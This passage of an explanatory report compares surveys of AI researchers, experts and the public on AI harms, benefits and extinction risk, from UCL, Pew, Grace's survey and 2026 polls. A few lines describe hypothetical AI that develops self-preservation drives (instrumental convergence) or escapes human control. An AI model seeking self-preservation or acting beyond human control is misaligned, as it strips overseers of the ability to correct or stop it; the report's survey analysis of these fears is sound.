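The UCL team expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's. To check, they reused questions from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. One question let respondents choose any number of ways AI could harm people's lives from a list. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Worse customer service came fourth for the public, while researchers were more worried about people spending less time with each other. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) gives the researchers' figures as 77% for misinformation, 65% for data use, 59% for cybercrime and 47% for reduced social contact.

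The two groups were much further apart on benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Among the public, the figures were 57% and 28%. Some 36% of the public did not believe AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

The researchers were, if anything, stricter than the public on copyright. Some 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers wanted AI companies to train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, compared with 37% of the British public, though a quarter of the public answered "don't know". Researchers were less concerned than the public about whether an AI system can explain its decisions.

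This comparison sets a worldwide sample from 2024 against a national one from 2023, and O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading it too precisely. However, they found no substantial differences between the views of researchers based in Britain and those based elsewhere. The matching top three is therefore decent evidence that the two groups share priorities, but only among the harms listed.

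### How much the 3.4% can tell us

A question about people's single biggest worry can't show what else worries them, so the answers don't establish Karanam's conclusion that AI researchers are not concerned about an existential threat. Even the most common answer got only 10.6%, and bias got 4.5%, so the same reasoning would imply that researchers aren't concerned about bias or any other risk.

The survey's results show how much the question format matters. When researchers chose from a list, 77% ticked misinformation, about 9 times the 8.8% who named it in the open question. On the list, 65% ticked personal data, about 16 times the 4.0% who named privacy in the open question. If existential risk followed either pattern, 30% or 55% of researchers would have ticked it. It might follow neither, and the paper reports no question that asked respondents directly whether extinction concerned them.

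The categories also split up similar fears. An answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" went under disempowerment, while one warning that AGI is approaching "but we are not ready" went under safety. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment add up to 12.0%. Since one answer could appear in several categories, the share of people whose answers fell into at least one of these five is between 4% and 12%. Not all of these answers expressed fear, as the sample answer for advanced AI only describes AGI as "the most interesting one".

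At the top of that range, fear of advanced AI would be larger than any single category in the table. But a fair comparison would also merge related categories on the other side. Power concentration, inequality, profit-driven development and criticism of technology companies add up to 13.0%, with the same problem of double counting. However the answers are grouped, extinction was far from dominating researchers' thoughts in 2024.

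The survey supports the claim that researchers have a wider range of worries than the best-known warnings suggest. O'Donovan and colleagues also say researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. That claim is harder to reconcile with the 51% who thought AGI was inevitable. They argue that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. But most arXiv authors are further from the most advanced systems than the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

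Karanam adds that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". She points to the larger group worried about alignment, and thinks the language of existential risk has spread from a Silicon Valley niche into the mainstream.

### The argument over probabilities

The main evidence that researchers do take extinction seriously is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 researchers responded in October 2023, 15% of those invited. All had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They are a narrower group than the UCL sample and closer to the core of AI research.

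Each respondent received one of three versions of the survey's question about the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The first covered any such outcome caused by AI advances, the second covered only the next 100 years, and the third covered outcomes caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI. The median answer was 5% for the first two and 10% for the third. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

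These numbers can't all be right, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but people seem to have given higher estimates when the question described a specific danger. The answers are better evidence that researchers don't dismiss the danger than that they think it has a 5% chance of happening.

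Most respondents (68%) thought that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would be more likely to have good long-run effects than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They think it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, conceals how diverse and uncertain their views are, and leaves no room to describe the risks in other terms. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the published estimates would be too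 high.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Respondents received $50, which gave people without strong feelings a reason to take part. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else.

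Grace accepts that some people didn't reply because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might be a tenth of those who didn't reply, though she doubts the share is that high. If it were, they would make up about 8.5% of everyone invited. Suppose they would all have answered zero, and the other people who didn't reply think like those who did. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which Grace says is still 5%. Sceptics like Dietterich would have to be far more common to change the median.

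People who had hardly considered the subject also said 5%, which is less helpful to her argument. Their answers make it unlikely that committed worriers produced the result, but they also suggest that for many respondents 5% was a first guess at a question they had never thought about.

Grace's criticism of the UCL survey is partly fair. She contrasts its 4% response rate with her own 15%, but her figure includes everyone who entered any answer, while the 4% includes only the responses that the UCL team analysed. By the same measure, 14% of those invited reached the end of her survey and 5.3% finished UCL's, which is still a wide gap. She also notes that O'Donovan and colleagues report no effort to measure whether respondents differed from non-respondents. Her own team looked up non-respondents and found, for example, that women were only about two-thirds as likely as average to take part.

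Each survey's outlook matches that of its funders. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for Grace's. UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, supported UCL's through a programme on responsible AI, according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Grace says she has little incentive to please her funders because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. The funding is a reason to check the survey questions, which both teams published.

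Grace concedes much of what the UCL team wanted to show. She writes that it is unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind rather than some other disaster, and that in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about other issues.

### Concern without urgency

Other results from her survey support this. About half the respondents rated how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. The largest share, 86%, said false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Next came the manipulation of public opinion (79%), then dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses and authoritarian rulers using it to control people (73% each). A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh by extreme concern alone, just below bias. Even so, each of the 11 developments drew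 substantial or extreme concern from more than 30% of those asked.

Some respondents read a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell, one of the experts consulted on the pause letter. He warns that an advanced AI system may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Of those who read it, 54% called this problem very important or one of the most important in the field. But they did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

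Researchers' views seem closer to the extinction statement than to the pause letter. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% wanted society to give more priority to research that reduces AI risks of any kind. But when asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose something slower, 27% the current speed and 39% something faster. The UCL respondents were a little more cautious the next year. Four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. Neither survey asked about the statement or the letter.

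For a smaller survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think engineers should guard against a disaster and also think the newspapers exaggerate it.

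Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool that people can switch off, and others saw it as something that might develop drives of its own, including self-preservation. Many knew little about the research behind the warnings, and 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. Respondents who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated.

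Field suggests that some scepticism therefore comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, but the evidence is thin. The correlation was −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Field also had respondents read a short passage about AI, in most cases one on the dangers of advanced technology, and their views barely changed.

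### What specialists in AI risk fear

The experts whom governments consult about AI risk are often people who study AI's harms rather than typical AI researchers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 such experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, see the spread of the group's answers and the reasons behind them, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds, and 214 people completed all of them.

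Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The organisers invited people from their own database, asked them to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let anyone nominate themselves through a form. They can trace 826 people through the first two routes, of whom 163 took part, which suggests that about 40% of the panel came through professional networks or the form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

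Each panellist chose the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%) and AI with dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Random choices from the 24 risks would have given each one 12.5% on average, so the top concern was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. These specialists had read each other's arguments but still did not agree on one main danger.

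The panellists' estimates of catastrophe are much more alarming. They put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carry on as they are. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to about 12% with "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures.

In this study, a catastrophe can mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something such as democracy. A wave of AI-assisted fraud could cross the financial threshold without killing anyone. In forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, the estimated probabilities for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Panellists also rated only the risks they knew about, so people who work on weapons rated the risks from weapons. The study is strong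 evidence that specialists expect serious trouble soon, but it does not estimate the risk of extinction.

### Question, sample or date?

Differences in the questions probably explain most of the gap between the 3.4% who named existential risk in 2024 and the 41% to 51% who gave it at least a 10% chance in 2023. When the two surveys used similar questions, they got similar answers. Misinformation topped the list in both, even though the teams disagreed about almost everything else.

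Survey results depend on who is asked, and this is clearest when different groups answer the same question. Field asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten safety researchers responded, mostly from a Cambridge fellowship that Field was also on, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. A panel of risk specialists, like the one in the Delphi study, will therefore tend to sound more worried than a sample of everyone who publishes on AI.

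The timing of a survey is the hardest thing to allow for. The UCL team collected its answers before reasoning models arrived, as Tech Brew notes, and well before extinction warnings reached the much wider audience that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes. The one clear precedent doesn't support the assumption that researchers have become more afraid since. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and the first two open letters, researchers' estimate of when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Yet their median estimate for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the average fell from 14% to 9%.

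The risks that come to mind first may have changed more than these estimates, because people tend to name what they have recently heard about. The UCL data allow a rough guess at one part of this effect. If progress since 2024 had convinced every respondent that AGI is inevitable, and they had then answered like those who already believed it, about 5% would worry most about existential risk or alignment. Making extinction a leading answer would take something more, such as a belief that AGI is close or a frightening incident.

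Two more recent expert surveys covered other topics. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) collected written views from 386 people in many fields on how AI might affect human resilience. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when panelists surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to reach certain milestones, not what worried them most.

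## Do experts and the public worry about the same harms?

In 2024, Pew Research Center asked AI experts and the public in the United States many of the same questions. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that the experts were far more optimistic about AI than the public but shared several of its worries.

### Whom Pew asked

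Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults between 12 and 18 August 2024. They came from a panel that Pew recruits by sampling home addresses at random, so nearly every US adult could be selected. Pew weighted the answers to match the population by gender, race, education, party and other characteristics.

The expert survey ran from 14 August to 31 October. Pew listed the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024, looked up email addresses for those who lived in the United States, and asked them to confirm that their work or research related to AI. It received 1,013 responses. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so Pew's "AI experts" include people who study or sell AI but don't build it.

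Nobody knows what the full population of American AI experts looks like, so Pew could not weight the experts' answers to match it. Pew warns that the results represent only the 1,013 experts who responded, and recruiting from a different list of conferences might have produced different figures. Differences of a few points between the experts and the public therefore mean little, but some of the gaps are far too big to dismiss for this reason.

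### The gap in outlook

Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. When Pew asked how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, 47% of experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned, while 15% of experts and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited. The remaining 38% of each group were equally excited and concerned.

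Experts were also more optimistic about how AI would affect them personally. Among experts, 76% thought AI was more likely to benefit them than to harm them. Among the public, 24% expected to benefit, 43% expected harm, and the rest were unsure. The experts may well have been right about themselves, since people who speak at AI conferences tend to benefit when AI succeeds. But that personal stake is a reason for caution about their other forecasts. For example, 73% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public.

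### Harm by harm

Pew also asked how concerned people were about specific problems. These are the shares who were extremely or very concerned:

| Concern | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Job losses | 25% | 56% |

Experts and the public were about equally worried about false information and bias. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) also reports that about two-thirds of experts were highly concerned about AI being used to impersonate people and 60% about the misuse of personal data, and that the public was more worried about both. Only about one in ten people in either group thought AI would be good for elections.

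The public's four figures in the table are within 11 points of one another, while the experts' figures span 45 points. The public may consider these harms about equally serious, or some people may give similar answers to every question because they are uneasy about AI in general and have no strong view about any particular harm.

The two groups disagreed most about jobs. Among the public, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs overall in the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. But about three-quarters of both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and about half or more of each expected fewer for journalists, software engineers and factory workers. Experts were much more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%), probably because they had more faith in the technology. About half of experts (51%) thought AI would be better than people at driving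 passengers around, but only 19% of the public agreed. The public was more likely than experts to expect job losses among musicians, teachers and doctors.

Some of this disagreement is about what AI can do, which experts presumably know more about. Expertise is less useful for settling the rest. For example, an economist may expect new jobs to replace the old ones within a decade but have no special authority on how bad that decade would be for a 55-year-old cashier.

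The public was also much more worried than the experts about human connection, but that gap may not hold everywhere. In the UCL survey, reduced social contact ranked higher among AI researchers than among the British public.

The two groups also had similar views on control and regulation of AI. 57% of experts and 55% of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. On regulation, 56% of experts and about six in ten adults were more worried that the US government would not go far enough than that it would go too far. Majorities of both groups had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively (53% of experts and 62% of the public) or that companies would develop and use it responsibly (55% and 59%). Many experts must therefore have expected AI to benefit the country and also wanted tighter rules. Respondents weren't asked which rules they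 wanted, so an expert who wanted safety tests for new models and a voter who wanted protection from layoffs could have given the same answer.

### Disagreements among the experts

In the expert survey, 63% of men thought AI would have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women. Among the public, the figures were 22% and 12%. Women experts were also much more worried than male experts about data misuse, bias and inaccurate information, though not about job losses or impersonation. Men and women in the public were mostly similarly concerned about specific harms.

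Including more women would have narrowed the gap between Pew's experts and the public only slightly, because the women experts were three times as likely to be optimistic as women in general. Pew's percentages imply that roughly a quarter of its experts were women. If half had been women, and the additional women had held the same views as those who responded, about 50% of the experts would have expected a positive effect instead of 56%, which is still nearly three times the public's 17%.

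Differences by race are harder to assess because too few Black and Hispanic experts responded for Pew to report their views separately. Among the experts surveyed, 73% said that people who design AI take the experiences and views of White adults into account at least somewhat well, but only 27% said so of Black adults and 25% of Hispanic adults.

Experts' trust in companies also varied by employer. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies and 59% of the public. The two groups of experts had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI.

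### High risks and high benefits

People asked about AI's overall effect have to weigh its benefits against its harms, so two people who agree about the harms can still give different answers. In *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Bao (2022) avoided this problem by asking about risks and benefits separately.

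In March and April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Bao emailed a survey to 29,655 scientists at US institutions who had published on AI between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 2,352 (8%) completed most of it, and the analysis covers the 2,199 outside the arts and humanities whose work was related to AI. They rated how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, five good and five bad, on a scale from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). *Whose AI?* (2022), an earlier study by Bao and colleagues, had asked 2,700 US adults about the same ten effects in February and March 2020.

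The scientists and the public thought the risks were about equally likely, and both groups' ratings averaged 4.6 across the five harms. Both gave ratings close to 5 for AI displacing workers and for AI giving some people too much power. They differed almost entirely on the benefits, which the scientists rated 4.8 on average and the public 3.9. For example, the scientists gave a rating of 5.2 for AI strengthening the US economy, while the public gave 3.7.

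Bao then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, and found five profiles among the scientists:

| Profile | Risks | Benefits | Share of scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High | High | 41% |
| Supportive | Low to moderate | High | 23% |
| Sceptical | High | Low to moderate | 21% |
| Ambiguous | Moderate | Moderate | 9% |
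| Indifferent | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | 6% |

The public sample contained no supportive group. In that sample, 29% were ambivalent, a smaller share than among the scientists, and 33% were sceptics, a larger share. These two groups, which both saw high risks, together made up 62% of each sample. But more than half of the worried members of the public saw little benefit, compared with about a third of the worried scientists.

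The most common view among scientists was that AI is both very promising and very risky. Their ratings of risks and benefits were almost unrelated, so scientists who expected large benefits were hardly less likely than others to expect serious harm. One possible explanation is that both depend on how capable AI becomes. A system good enough to improve medical diagnosis across a country could also put people out of work, and would give whoever controlled it a lot of power. Bao expected scientists who collaborate with other disciplines to be more ambivalent, because they meet a wider range of views, but found no clear effect. News habits were modestly related to the ratings. Scientists who followed political news closely rated the risks higher, and those who followed science news rated both risks and benefits slightly higher.

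The two samples are two years apart and both predate ChatGPT. The public's benefit scores were also close to 4, the middle of the scale, which people may choose when they don't know, so some of the apparent scepticism may have been uncertainty. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and again found that people saw both risks and benefits.

Bao's results also help explain Pew's findings on jobs. In 2022, AI scientists thought AI was about as likely to displace workers as the public did, but two years later only a quarter of Pew's experts were highly concerned about job losses. Displaced workers may find other jobs, and people can think something is likely without being very concerned about it.

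### The famous names

Conference speakers and published scientists are mostly unknown to the public. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) looked instead at the 100 people on the 2023 Time100 AI, Time magazine's list of the most influential people in AI. The list includes 43 chief executives, founders and co-founders, alongside researchers, artists and political advisers. Of the 100, 41 are women or nonbinary people, 11 are billionaires, and 31 work in Silicon Valley.

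The team took these people's hopes and fears about AI from interviews published in Time, rather than surveying them. It then recruited 330 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, with quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. The participants described their own hopes and fears before seeing anyone else's.

Jobs were the most common theme in both groups. The public mentioned job losses 144 times, about twice as often as the next theme, advances in medicine and other social services. The influential people mentioned jobs 13 times, just ahead of privacy (12) and the irresponsible use of AI (11). They also talked about AI worsening international conflict, which was not among the public's main themes.

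Participants then browsed the influential people's views and voted on a series of pairs drawn from 40 of their hopes and fears. They had to imagine looking back from ten years in the future and choose which of the two they wished society had spent money on. These are some of the results:

| Goal | Rank out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Ensure AI upholds human and fundamental rights | 1 |
| Avoid letting AI operate without human oversight | 3 |
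| Set clear objectives and strict guardrails | 4 |
| Prevent AI from destroying humanity | 6 |
| Prevent AI from centralizing power in a few hands | 9 |
| Remove bias from AI-supported hiring | 30 |
| Avoid using AI to develop new pathogens | 34 |
| Avoid strict regulation slowing AI down | 40 |

Bias in hiring ranked 30th, although more than half of Pew's respondents were highly concerned about bias in AI decisions. Many people evidently care about bias but would spend the money on something else first. The low rank for pathogens is more surprising, because AI helping to destroy humanity ranked sixth, and an engineered disease is one of the main ways people think that could happen. Participants seem to have preferred broad goals to narrow ones.

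Moreira and colleagues conclude that the public fears losing control of AI, while the influential people emphasise regulation, "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money. Their data can't show motives, however, and the public didn't object to regulation. It ranked strict guardrails near the top and avoiding strict regulation last.

The team also measured how closely different groups on the list matched the public's ranking. People under 38 matched it best, followed by academics and people who weren't billionaires. People over 38 matched it worst, and billionaires and people working in Silicon Valley also matched it poorly. Women and people of colour on the list didn't closely match women and people of colour in the public sample. Like Pew's figures on gender, this suggests that people who resemble a group don't necessarily share its priorities.

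These comparisons are less reliable than Pew's. Some of the subgroups are tiny, and Time tailored each interview to the person's achievements, so a campaigner for fair hiring would naturally have talked about fair hiring. The public could also vote only on hopes and fears that the influential people had raised, so any public worry that none of the 100 mentioned would be missing from the results.

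### The public in 2026

The public remains pessimistic about AI, and on some measures has become more so. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. Over the next 20 years, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, 16% a positive one, and 31% an equal mixture. When asked about the effect on them personally, 31% expected it to be negative and 23% positive. The fall from 43% who expected personal harm in 2024 doesn't show that people are less worried, because the earlier question didn't offer "equally positive and negative" as an answer, which 27% chose in 2026.

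In the same survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. Most respondents (71%) thought its increased use would make their personal information less secure, while 3% thought the opposite. The share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in 2024 to 67%. About half of adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, but this familiarity hasn't made people much fonder of AI.

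Answers to Pew's longest-running question have changed less. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 52% of US adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June 2026 were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, in the first survey after ChatGPT's release, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The question doesn't measure whether people who were already "more concerned than excited" have become more worried.

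Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a sharper recent change in the Bentley University-Gallup survey. The share of US adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, returning to about its 2023 level of 40%. Only 9% think AI does more good than harm. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%.

In 2026, Gallup found that 79% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025 and 75% before that. Young adults, many of whom are now looking for their first job, used to worry less about jobs than older people did. Among people aged 18 to 29, the figure rose from 62% to 75% in a single year. This age group also had the largest increase in the belief that AI does more harm than good, from 36% to 47%.

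None of these 2026 polls included both experts and the public, so they can't show whether the gap between the two has grown. Gallup's 79% isn't comparable to the 39% of Pew's experts who expected fewer jobs, because the experts answered two years earlier and about the next 20 years rather than the next ten.

### Why worried experts are unusual

Typical AI experts are less worried about AI than the public is. Even when they consider harms as likely as the public does, as the scientists in Bao's study did, they expect more benefits. The experts who issue public warnings are therefore unusual among experts, and their greater worry may bring their views closer to the public's.

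Most of the public in 2026 thought AI was moving too fast, as did the pause letter's signers who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec. Only about a third of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 were most hopeful about slower progress. The dates and questions differ, but if a government replaced the signers on an advisory panel with randomly chosen AI researchers, the panel's views would probably become more typical of the field and less like the public's.

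People who are equally worried about AI may fear different things. A scientist who fears losing control of superintelligence and a cashier who fears losing her job could both tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited. Typical experts largely share the public's worries about false information, bias and weak regulation, so the public doesn't need unusual experts to raise them. The public's worries most exceed those of typical experts on jobs and human connection. Of the best-known warnings, the pause letter raised job losses, but the extinction statement mentions neither work nor relationships.

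## Does the public share the fear that AI could threaten human survival?

In July 2023, about two months after the extinction statement appeared, the polling company YouGov asked 1,001 US voters whether they agreed with its exact wording, in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% agreed. The following month, WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported a YouGov survey of registered voters in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. By these measures, the fear was already common in both parties when most Americans had never used a chatbot.

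But it is easy to agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority when the statement doesn't specify how many other priorities there may be or what anyone would have to give up. A voter could agree with it and with similar statements about antibiotic resistance and asteroids, then vote based on the price of petrol. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone might also agree, because they think somebody should be working on the risk.

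Another survey from 2023 suggests that many people did think it unlikely. YouGov asked Americans about nine things that might wipe out humanity. Nuclear weapons came first, with 70% calling them at least somewhat likely to do so, followed by world war (67%) and an act of God (62%). AI came seventh, at 44%, ahead of a global inability to have children (36%) and an alien invasion (25%).

### The same sentence at Harvard

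Agreement with the statement also depends heavily on who is asked. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after. Among those 89, agreement with the extinction statement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

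Two years earlier, a student association had asked 273 Harvard undergraduates about the same statement, and only about 40% agreed. AI improved a great deal between the two surveys, but most of the difference probably comes from self-selection. The later respondents had chosen to spend an evening hearing why superintelligence would kill everyone, so they were not typical of Harvard students or the wider public.

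People can also agree with the statement without expecting extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Before the talk, 43% of the audience put the chance of such an outcome below 40%. Since 93% agreed with the statement, at least 36% must have agreed with it and also put the chance below 40%.

Those who had heard little about the subject changed their minds most. Of these 15 people, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The public might therefore become more worried as more people hear the argument, but the evidence is weak. The groups were small, the speaker helped to write the study, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just listened to him may have felt pressure to agree.

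### Five polls in sixteen days

The risk of human extinction from AI was in the news for much of September 2026. An Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Landymore (2026) recounts in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Dario Amodei then published an essay urging the leading US AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it.

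Polls soon followed. Politico's came first, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives its full breakdown. The next two were by CBS News with YouGov, covered in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and by Reuters with Ipsos, covered in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The Quinnipiac poll and one by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, overlapped at the end of the month. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives Quinnipiac's sample, and Boston 25 News carries the Associated Press report.

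| Poll | Dates (September 2026) | US adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 | 2,064 | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% said moderate or higher |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 | 2,051 | AI acting on its own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 | 1,277 | Whether AI companies have done enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worried that they have not |
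| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | 1,202 | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 | 2,140 | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% said extremely or very important |

Only the Politico and Quinnipiac questions are about human survival. The Reuters/Ipsos poll used the phrase "serious harm to society", which could mean anything from mass layoffs to a plague, so it is a coincidence that its figure and Quinnipiac's are both 73%.

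Even on the two survival questions, Landymore's "terrified" is too strong a word for the people who gave worried answers, because those answers could reflect very different estimates of the risk. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, but a person who puts the chance at 1 in 200 can sincerely agree that they could. In the Politico poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% saw a moderate one, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. "Moderate" was the most common of the three worried answers, and it might mean 5% to one person and 50% to another.

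Far fewer people agree when asked whether extinction is likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The Argument, a magazine, surveyed them between 29 May and 3 June 2026. This was before the September warnings, but the wording must account for much of the gap between 27% and 73%.

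Survey respondents can also interpret the word "concerned" in different ways. In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an online discussion of an early YouGov poll on AI and extinction, one participant argued that the wording of YouGov's question about concern probably biased the results. When asked how concerned they are about the end of the human race, some people will report how much it worries them day to day, while others will report how bad it would be, and nearly everyone agrees that it would be very bad.

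The effect of the September warnings on public opinion is also less clear than the headlines suggest. AP-NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. But 63% had already said "too quickly" in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), as had 71% in a YouGov poll in May. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change within the margin of error. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, hardly changed since March.

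Fear of extinction does seem to have grown over a longer period. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey of 1,110 US adults in late November and early December 2024, in which 36% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. In 2026, YouGov reported concern above that level among both liberals and conservatives.

### Worried, but about other things too

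The survey by The Argument offers the clearest evidence of how high a priority voters give this fear. Although 27% of voters thought extinction likely, only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues, for any reason. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity but did not put it in their top two, which amounts to 25 of every 27 people who thought extinction likely.

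This looks absurd if we take the answers literally. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until voters see effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI a salient issue. Some respondents may also not quite believe what they tell pollsters about extinction. The online discussion of YouGov's poll draws a parallel with climate change. Over half of young people in one survey said that humanity was doomed, yet support for Europe's green parties had not surged.

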